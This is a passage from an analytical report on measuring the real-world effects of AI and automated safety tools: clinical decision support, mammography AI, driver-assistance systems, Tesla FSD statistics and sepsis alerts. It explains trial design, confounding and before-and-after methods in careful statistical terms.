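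Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is also consistent with no effect.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose there were just two such clinics, and that the first had sicker patients:

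| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 400 | 16 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 100 | 1 (1.0%) | 600 | 8 (1.3%) |
| Both | 1,100 | 31 (2.8%) | 1,000 | 24 (2.4%) |

In this invented example, the tool prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, yet it looks harmful overall because most of its patients went to Clinic A. Such an imbalance can easily arise when a clinic has only six or so officers, since chance may put most of them in one arm. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. The trial's adjusted ratio deserves more weight because it was the main analysis from the start and the separate estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. But the size of the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted results is a reason for caution, since randomisation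 balances groups only on average and this trial had few clusters per clinic.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The final 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, which gives a standard error of (ln 1.08 − ln 0.55) / 3.92, or 0.172, on the logarithmic scale. For the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect had to be about 2.8 standard errors. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.62, or a fall in treatment failure of about 38%, from 2.0% to just under 1.3%. If the tool reduces the odds of failure by 23%, as the adjusted estimate suggests, the trial had only about a one in three chance of reaching significance.

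A trial with 80% power for that effect would have needed about 32,000 patients. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, puts the number at about 139,000. The standard sample-size formula gives a similar number for detecting a 23% reduction in hospitalisations and deaths, which occurred in fewer than 4 in 1,000 patients. The trial's results therefore make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible and would matter across the hundreds of thousands of visits Penda handles each year.

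### From advice to treatment

The tool did improve the notes again. Among 2,000 visits that the family physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. Specific treatments changed less. Among patients with a high fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Agweyu and colleagues also found no clear improvement in malaria prescribing or in the diagnosis of hypertension and childhood malnutrition. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed real effects. But the tool apparently changed some prescriptions as well as the notes, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient. That was more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

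Poor advice explains little of the gap. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged only 42 unsafe or inappropriate, but they objected to what the clinician did next in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored 232 of the alerts, so in at least 484 of the 716 cases they had followed the advice in whole or in part. For many patients, then, the alert seems to have led to some change, but not enough.

Even perfect compliance might not have measurably lowered the failure rate. Alastair Denniston, another investigator, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions clear up on their own, so better reasoning may change few outcomes. Penda also already had regular audits and feedback for its clinicians, so it had less room to improve than a clinic without them.

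Other tools show a similar gap. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed studies published from 2011 to 2025. According to *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* (Yesil, 2026), neither of the two reviewed trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit, and in one, on muscle and joint problems, patients functioned better with usual care. The studies covered quite different tools and conditions, so they don't point to a common cause.

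### Checking the plans against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading the model's feedback. A physician examined each patient afresh and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Having examined the patient, the physician could judge the plans on more than the notes.

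Each patient in this study had both an assisted and an unassisted plan, so there were no separate trial arms, and the physician read the two plans in random order. A software error put the unassisted plan first for all the early patients, so the researchers used only the ratings of later patients' plans. The design comes unusually close to observing the counterfactual, because the same worker had planned care for the same patient without assistance minutes earlier. But it does so only for the plan, because no patient was treated according to either version. The design may also overstate the model's benefit, since people sometimes improve a plan simply by looking at it again, and a worker who expects feedback may take less care over the first draft.

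The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the advice, and reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and feedback reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a necessary medicine, but the number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

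As a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whatever the health worker had planned. After feedback, health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive. They dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which were negative, so the model prevented some unnecessary testing. It did not significantly improve the detection or treatment of any of the three conditions.

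Three academic physicians then reviewed the records of 59 patients without meeting them. They found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans, and the share with errors was 16 percentage points lower among the assisted plans. For the same patients, the physicians on site saw an improvement of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen these patients because the on-site ratings showed serious harm or a large difference between the two plans, so the percentages do not apply to patients in general. The disagreement still matters because both groups judged the same plans.

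Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for much of the difference between the academics' ratings and the on-site physicians'. The model often recommended more care for these patients, and the academics valued this more highly. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which. Penda's reviewers, like the academics, had not met the patients, so their ratings may also have overstated the gain.

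The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. GPT-5 judged that 53% of the model's suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of all suggestions, and 58% of the ones they followed brought the plan closer, hardly better than choosing at random. The model was partly working from incomplete notes, but even when the researchers gave it the physician's own observations, it made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

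These results do not transfer directly to Penda. The Kano workers train mainly for outreach and basic care, and they said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. They also knew their plans would not be carried out. But an evaluation at Penda also needs at least one judge who knows more about the patient than the notes contain.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

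Breast screening eventually produces an outcome that can be used to judge how well scans were read. Swedish programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial could randomise individual women because the software works on stored images, which staff could send for either kind of reading.

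*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites a later analysis in which the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Detection is a process measure, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm without any benefit.

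An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate of interval cancers is a good outcome measure because it reflects what screening missed. If the software leads a radiologist to pass over a growing tumour, the tumour will often cause symptoms, and the diagnosis will raise the rate in the AI arm. Labelling more harmless growths as cancer does not lower the rate.

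Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 1.18 just met that condition. The trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does show that radiologists could do much less reading without a large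 increase in missed cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. The share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. But most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, so any harmless cancers among them would inflate it too. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI arm also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which fits that view, though the numbers are small.

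Interval cancers also have a limitation as a measure, because some were not visible at screening or did not yet exist. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 31%. The other cancers would have appeared in both arms of a trial and diluted any difference between them. If the Swedish figure is similar, even perfect human reading would prevent fewer than a third of interval cancers. A true 12% reduction would then be more than a third of the largest possible reduction, but confirming it would take a larger trial.

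### What the trials could have missed

The most obvious gap in the trial evidence is rare harms. In the Penda trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds of these events. Independent reviewers attributed none of the events to the tool, but their judgements about individual cases cannot narrow the interval. Agweyu and colleagues caution against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

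The follow-up was also short, at 14 days. That is long enough to discover that a child sent home with a cold had pneumonia, but not that an adult with untreated high blood pressure will have a stroke. The academic physicians in Kano saw the most value in the model's advice on problems like untreated high blood pressure. The researchers also lost contact with more patients in the tool arm (61) than in the other (29). At the usual failure rate, these patients would add only one or two failures to either arm, but patients who cannot be reached may not be typical.

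Contamination, in which the comparison group gets some of the benefit of the tool, makes a useful tool look less useful. Officers from both arms worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some in the comparison arm access to AI Consult. Earlier exposure may have mattered more. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison arm had presumably just spent eleven weeks with the tool. Korom and colleagues had concluded that clinicians learned from it to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and one clinician had noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If those lessons lasted, some officers in the comparison arm were still benefiting from the tool during the trial. Randomising separate clinics that had never used it would have avoided this, but would have reduced precision,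 as already described.

Trials also take longer than the time between software releases. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past Norwegian screening data, compared that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). It would therefore have sent more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but there was no sign that it would have caught more of those that screening missed. The Penda trial used GPT-4o. Before the last patients had completed their follow-up, OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reported that the company's newer model, o3, had doubled GPT-4o's score on a health benchmark.

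One reply is that these trials test a workflow, which can outlast the model inside it. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could replace the model without rebuilding the rest. The tool that officers used in the trial also reflected decisions about when to check the notes, which problems deserve a red alert and how to present the advice. The 2025 study gives some support to the idea that these decisions matter as much as the model. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, and they left red alerts unresolved about as often as the comparison group would have. After managers and colleagues began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their peers, the reduction in errors grew to 13% and unresolved alerts fell by about half, with the same model. Some of the further drop in errors could be chance, because the two intervals overlap, and Penda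 had also made the software faster and revised its instructions during that first month.

The reply is stronger for some findings than for others. If patients in the 2026 trial failed to benefit because clinicians only partly followed the advice, or because they would have recovered anyway, the same obstacles would limit a better model. If GPT-4o missed the few dangerous cases, patients might benefit from a better model. Safety findings are the least likely to carry over. A new model with more medical knowledge might still raise more false alarms, or respond so slowly that the patient has already left with the prescription. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed.

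Penda can at least test for some of these problems before replacing the model. Its software has a shadow mode, used for the comparison group in 2025, in which the model checks every visit and records its alerts but clinicians do not see them. Running a new model this way would show how quickly it responds and where its alerts differ from those of the old one. Penda would still need a comparison in live use to find out whether clinicians act on the new alerts and whether patients are better off. It could do this cheaply by giving the new model to a random half of its clinicians first, as it did in 2025, and following the patients for longer than two weeks.

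## Comparing vehicles with and without a safety system

Penda could choose which of its clinicians got the tool, but nobody assigns emergency braking to drivers at random. Drivers get it by buying a particular model or option package, and those who pay extra for it may be older, richer or more careful than those who don't. Their cars are also newer on average. Besides this confounding, researchers usually lack a measure of exposure, because police records cover the cars that crashed but don't show how far the other cars drove.

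### Quasi-induced exposure

The usual solution is to estimate exposure from the crashes themselves, a method called quasi-induced exposure. The analyst starts with the crashes that the system should prevent. For emergency braking, these are crashes in which the car ran into the back of another vehicle. The analyst then picks a control crash, which the system should not affect. The standard choice is a crash in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car. This can happen to anyone waiting at a traffic light, so the number of control crashes should rise with the amount of driving in traffic, whatever the car's own brakes can do. Dividing relevant crashes by control crashes gives a kind of crash rate, with control crashes in place of miles:

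effectiveness = 1 − (R₁/C₁) / (R₀/C₀)

R is the number of relevant crashes and C is the number of control crashes, with 1 denoting cars that have the system and 0 denoting cars that don't.

The counts below come from *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and NHTSA. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds and analyses the group's data.

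| | With emergency braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Car ran into the vehicle ahead (relevant) | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Another vehicle ran into the car (control) | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Relevant crashes per control crash | 0.235 | 0.496 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |

Cars with emergency braking had 0.235 relevant crashes for every control crash, compared with 0.496 for cars without it. The effectiveness is therefore 1 − 0.235/0.496, or 53%, even though the cars with emergency braking had more relevant crashes in total. The uncertainty interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from about 50% to 55%.

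In practice, analysts use logistic regression, which also adjusts for other differences between the groups. With this many crashes, confounding by those differences is a bigger concern than chance. When PARTS adjusted for model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet, the estimate fell to 48%, outside the confidence interval of the unadjusted estimate.

### Could harder braking cause crashes from behind?

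A car that brakes suddenly on its own might surprise the driver behind and be hit. Cars with the system would then have extra control crashes, which would be counted as evidence of more driving. If a system prevented no crashes but made crashes from behind 10% more common, the formula would give an effectiveness of 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, so the harm would appear as a benefit.

Quasi-induced exposure cannot show whether cars with emergency braking are hit from behind more often, because it uses those same crashes to measure exposure. To check, PARTS collected odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles from nine carmakers, which each supplied one small SUV and one pickup model. After adjustment, cars with emergency braking were hit from behind 6% less often per mile (interval 1% to 10%). A more cautious analysis, which treated each vehicle separately, gave an interval from 14% less often to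 3% more often, so a large increase is unlikely. Using miles instead of control crashes, PARTS estimated that emergency braking prevented 50% of the relevant crashes, close to the 48% from quasi-induced exposure.

The 6% gap may not be an effect of the brakes. It was 12% before adjustment, and PARTS could not link mileage to the driver's age or sex, so differences between drivers may explain some of the remaining gap. Odometers also don't record the weather or the time of day. Police reports record these for both kinds of crash, which is one reason researchers still use control crashes even when they have mileage data.

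### What PARTS found

The largest published analysis of injuries is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Nine carmakers supplied factory records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched the vehicles' identification numbers to police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had crashed. The analysis adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol or drugs, distraction, seat belts and the presence of anyone over 65. It also adjusted for weather, light, the road and its speed limit, the state and year, and the type and age of the car. The control crashes were again those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

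| System | Relevant crashes | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury | Reduction, serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning only | Running off the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
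| Warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Running off the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

For pedestrian braking, "all crashes" includes only crashes with at least a possible injury, because people often don't report crashes without one. Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane, while lane centring steers continuously.

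Emergency braking reduces serious and fatal injuries less than moderate ones, so its effect on minor crashes does not reliably indicate its effect on deaths. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems do not handle well. Its data included too few deaths to estimate the effect on deaths alone. The figures also combine crashes that the systems prevented with crashes in which they only reduced injuries, and the injury ratings come from police officers rather than doctors.

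Other research also supports the finding that emergency braking has a large effect. GM (2026) announced a University of Michigan study of about 12 million GM vehicles, which found that those with specific safety features had significantly fewer crashes of certain types. But a system that halves front-to-rear crashes reduces total crashes by a smaller share. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) describes an insurance study of one Nissan model in which emergency braking with a collision warning reduced claims for damage to other people's property by only 8%, though those claims include many low-speed bumps.

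The lane-keeping results are much less certain, because the measured effect is only 5% and an error of a few per cent in the control crashes could change it substantially. Suppose cars with lane keeping also have emergency braking, and most of the comparison cars have neither. The true effect of lane keeping would be about 11% if emergency braking reduces the control crashes, in which a car is hit from behind, by 6%, but only about 2% if it increases them by 3%. These crashes are also a poor control for road departures, which are more common in rural areas with high speed limits, where there is less traffic to hit a car from behind. A separate NHTSA study of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 estimated that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road departure, but the interval runs from 2% to 42%.

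Emergency braking appears to be improving. The estimated reduction in all front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. However, too few of the newer cars lack the system to form a comparison group, so the later figure depends on PARTS's assumption that the trend among older cars without emergency braking continued from model year 2020 on. As the system becomes standard, studies of this kind will have to rely increasingly on such assumptions or compare better systems with worse ones.

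PARTS cannot yet tell buyers which systems are better. It pools the carmakers' results to keep them anonymous, and according to NHTSA's *PARTS*, all participants must agree before the partnership acts. It publishes the conditions in which a technology seems weaker. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with emergency braking made up an unusually large share of front-to-rear crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. Cars with pedestrian braking made up an unusually large share of crashes with people aged 15 to 19. PARTS treats these results as leads for further research because the study did not directly measure effectiveness.

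### Equipped or switched on

All these estimates compare cars built with a system and cars built without it. PARTS has no data on whether the system was on when a car crashed, so the estimates describe the average effect of having a system, including in cars whose owners have turned it off. The Penda trial similarly counted patients whose clinicians ignored the alerts. A regulator deciding whether to require a system needs this average, because some people will switch the system off even if it is required.

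Most drivers leave emergency braking on, so the distinction between having it and using it matters little. The distinction matters more for lane keeping. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites research in which only about half of drivers kept it on, even when the car remembered the setting. If it were on for half of all driving and nothing else differed, a 5% reduction in crashes among equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 10% while it was on. But driving with it on probably differs in other ways from driving with it off. Drivers who frequently drift get the most interventions, and they may be more likely to get annoyed and turn it off.

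This problem is most extreme for partial driving automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes continuously while the driver watches the road. The driver has to switch it on. Cicchino describes a study of GM's version, Super Cruise. Owners had never used it in 28% of the cars that had it, and in nearly half of the rest, it was on for less than 10% of the distance driven on suitable roads.

### Partial automation and the slow-road test

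Cicchino, of IIHS, examined whether partial automation prevents crashes that emergency braking and lane keeping do not. She used police reports from 17 states and odometer readings to calculate crash rates per mile for model year 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues. On highways, Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than those with emergency braking alone, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane keeping alone. Both results were of borderline statistical significance, and the cars with partial automation had about 70 crashes of each type.

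She then checked the result with a negative control, a comparison in which the system should make little or no difference. If a difference appears anyway, something else is probably causing it. (A negative control is different from a control crash, which measures exposure.) Her negative control was driving on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use partial automation. Below 37 mph, Nissan's system can centre the car in its lane only when the car is following another vehicle.

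| Rogues with partial automation, compared with crash avoidance alone | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer (0 to 45) | 43% fewer (20 to 59) |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer (0 to 44) | 31% fewer (7 to 49) |

The apparent benefit was at least as large on the slow roads, so the cars or their owners probably differed in some other way. Headlights may explain part of the difference. Lane-departure crashes on highways were 43% less common in the dark among the cars with partial automation, and IIHS found that those cars were more likely to have good headlights. But in other IIHS research, better headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, and they should matter less in rear-end crashes because the car ahead has tail lights. People who paid for the option may also have driven more carefully.

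This negative control is imperfect because Nissan's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, also works on slow roads, even if few people use it there. The odometer readings also combined distance on all roads. If owners with partial automation did more of their driving on highways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and the highway figures would understate any benefit. To explain the whole 43% gap, the share of their distance driven on slow roads would have to be 43% smaller, which seems too large a difference, but a smaller one could still hide a modest benefit.

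For BMWs from 2013 to 2017, Cicchino found a different kind of confounding. Insurance data had shown 13% fewer property-damage claims for cars with emergency braking and 25% fewer for those that also had adaptive cruise control. But every car with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar. In some models it worked at any speed, while the radar-only version stopped working above 35 mph. No statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the cruise control from that of the better braking, so Cicchino did not analyse rear-end crashes for BMWs. Partial automation made no clear difference to lane-departure crashes (11% fewer, with an interval from 32% fewer to 17% more).

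Both systems were early designs, so newer ones may do better, but the later PARTS results give little sign of that for steering. Adding lane centring to lane keeping did not reduce road departures overall, although PARTS could not tell when drivers were using it. Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of crashes. Cicchino estimates that highway automation could plausibly prevent 6% of police-reported crashes. If drivers used it for half their highway miles, that share would fall to 3%, and emergency braking and lane keeping already prevent some of those crashes.

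### Tesla's miles with automation on and off

Tesla can avoid uncertainty about whether a system was in use because its cars record when automation is on. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives on highways and city streets, but unlike a driverless taxi, it needs a driver who watches the road and can take over. Tesla's figures for North America, reported by Teslarati (2026), show one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD and one every 2.18 million miles in Teslas driven manually with emergency braking and similar features. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reused. On these figures, major collisions are 59% less common per mile with FSD.

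The comparison is difficult because drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they use it more on highways, where all cars crash less per mile. In *Article 39*, a submission for approval in Europe, Tesla published the data needed to see how much this matters. The figures below are for North America in 2025.

| Road | Share of miles by hand | Share of miles with FSD | Major collisions per million miles by hand | With FSD | Reduction |
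|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 50% |
| Local access | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 61% |

If people driving by hand had used the same mix of roads as FSD, they would have had 0.39 major collisions per million miles instead of 0.51, without driving any better. FSD's rate was 49% lower than the adjusted rate, compared with 61% lower than the unadjusted one. Cicchino describes an earlier study by Goodall that made a similar adjustment for Tesla's older system, Autopilot, and also found a smaller difference than Tesla had reported.

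A 49% reduction would still be large, but road type is only one influence on when drivers use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that the results are not causal estimates. Drivers may take over in heavy rain or before a difficult junction. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, which includes collisions just after a takeover but not those half a minute later. The cars may also differ, because Tesla included only cars with its Hardware 4 computer in the FSD group but describes no such restriction for the cars driven by hand.

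These factors could explain the whole remaining difference only if they made driving by hand about twice as dangerous on each type of road. That would be a large effect, but it is possible, since the rate for driving by hand is nearly five times as high on local roads as on highways.

Tesla could compare owners instead of miles. It could calculate the collision rate of FSD users across all their driving, whether the system was on or off, and compare it with the rate of similar owners who don't use FSD. If drivers merely use FSD for the easy miles, their collision rate will be low with it on and high with it off, and their overall rate will be no lower than that of similar owners. As a negative control, Tesla could also check whether FSD users already crashed less before they had it.

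The comparisons with other cars are weaker. Koopman, who calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and that Tesla's group without active safety features consists of Teslas made before 2014. The difference that Tesla attributes to FSD therefore includes any benefit from newer brakes and sensors.

Tesla also has to construct the US average from government data that count different events. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed by all the miles driven in the country. A car with a dented bumper therefore counts if the other car needed a tow, while a Tesla counts only if its own restraints deploy. This makes the average driver look worse, but the government data also miss crashes that nobody reported to the police, which makes the average driver look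 better. Tesla estimates the US average for highways by applying the pattern across road types in its own manually driven cars to the national total, rather than by counting crashes on US highways.

The mix of roads can also make FSD look worse. The blogger Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that FSD's safety is declining, and notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% within a year. At the 2025 rates, that shift would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7% even if FSD's safety on each type of road stayed the same. Changes over time, like comparisons with manual driving, therefore have to be examined separately for each type of road.

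In Tesla's first European figures, FSD had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles between April and July 2026, while Teslas driven by hand had 88 in 266.8 million (EV Wire, 2026). At the manual rate, FSD would have had about 8.6. By the rule of three, its true rate is probably below 0.12 per million miles, compared with 0.33 for driving by hand. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but drivers' choices about when to use FSD might.

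Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that two US senators asked NHTSA in June to examine Tesla's statistics on Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla has since joined the list of carmakers that have contributed data to PARTS, and NHTSA now counts 13 of them. That could eventually allow an independent comparison, but factory records alone would not be enough, because owners can add FSD after they buy the car. PARTS would also need records of who had FSD and when they used it.

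## Before-and-after studies in hospitals, and predictions that change the outcome

Researchers can compare cars that have emergency braking with cars that don't, because both are on the road at the same time. But a hospital that buys a sepsis alert usually switches it on for every patient at once, so researchers have to compare those patients with the hospital's earlier patients or with patients at other hospitals.

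### Whether the alert arrives before the doctor

An alert helps only if staff haven't already noticed the problem. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who got antibiotics late, only 7% of all patients with sepsis.

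Epic and the Michigan team had dated the onset of sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to detect cases that a doctor has just identified. The Michigan team discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites figures showing that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

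Epic's second version, released in 2022, is more accurate. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When it caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Whether patients benefit depends on how staff use the extra time, which a study of accuracy does not measure.

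### The same hospital before and after

The simplest way to measure the benefit is to compare patients treated before the system was switched on with those treated after. This assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changed. Suppose better training had been lowering a hospital's sepsis death rate by half a point a year, from 12% in the first year to 10.5% in the fourth. If the hospital then installed an alert that had no effect, and the rate kept falling to 10% and 9.5% in the next two years, the average after the alert would be 1.5 points lower than the average before it.

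An interrupted time series avoids this error. Researchers fit a trend to the earlier data, project it forward and compare the later results with the projection. They have to assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed around the time the alert was introduced.

*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (2026) used both methods for a system called BIAlert-Sepsis. It covered 6,168 patients from January 2011 to March 2019 and 1,871 from then until June 2024, excluding the Covid period. The share of sepsis patients admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%, and the average cost of an admission fell by about €1,900. Eight years of earlier data help to establish a trend, but doctors may have treated sepsis differently in the early years. Admission to intensive care also depends on how many beds are free.

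The best-known evidence on deaths comes from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. It alerts the nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the alert was introduced with 1,152 in the first 145 days after. The hospital death rate was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period, allowing for season, trend and how ill the patients were, projected that the later rate would have been 11.4% without the alert. The reported benefit is the difference between this projection and the actual 9.5%, which is 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 3.5) and corresponds to 22 lives saved in five months.

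More than half of that benefit comes from a projected rise in deaths that did not occur. The plain before-and-after difference is an improvement of only 0.8 points, with an interval from about 1.1 points worse to 2.7 points better. The projection may be right, since the five months ran from December to April and winter could have brought more deaths. But the patients' ages, chronic illnesses and organ-failure scores were almost the same in both periods.

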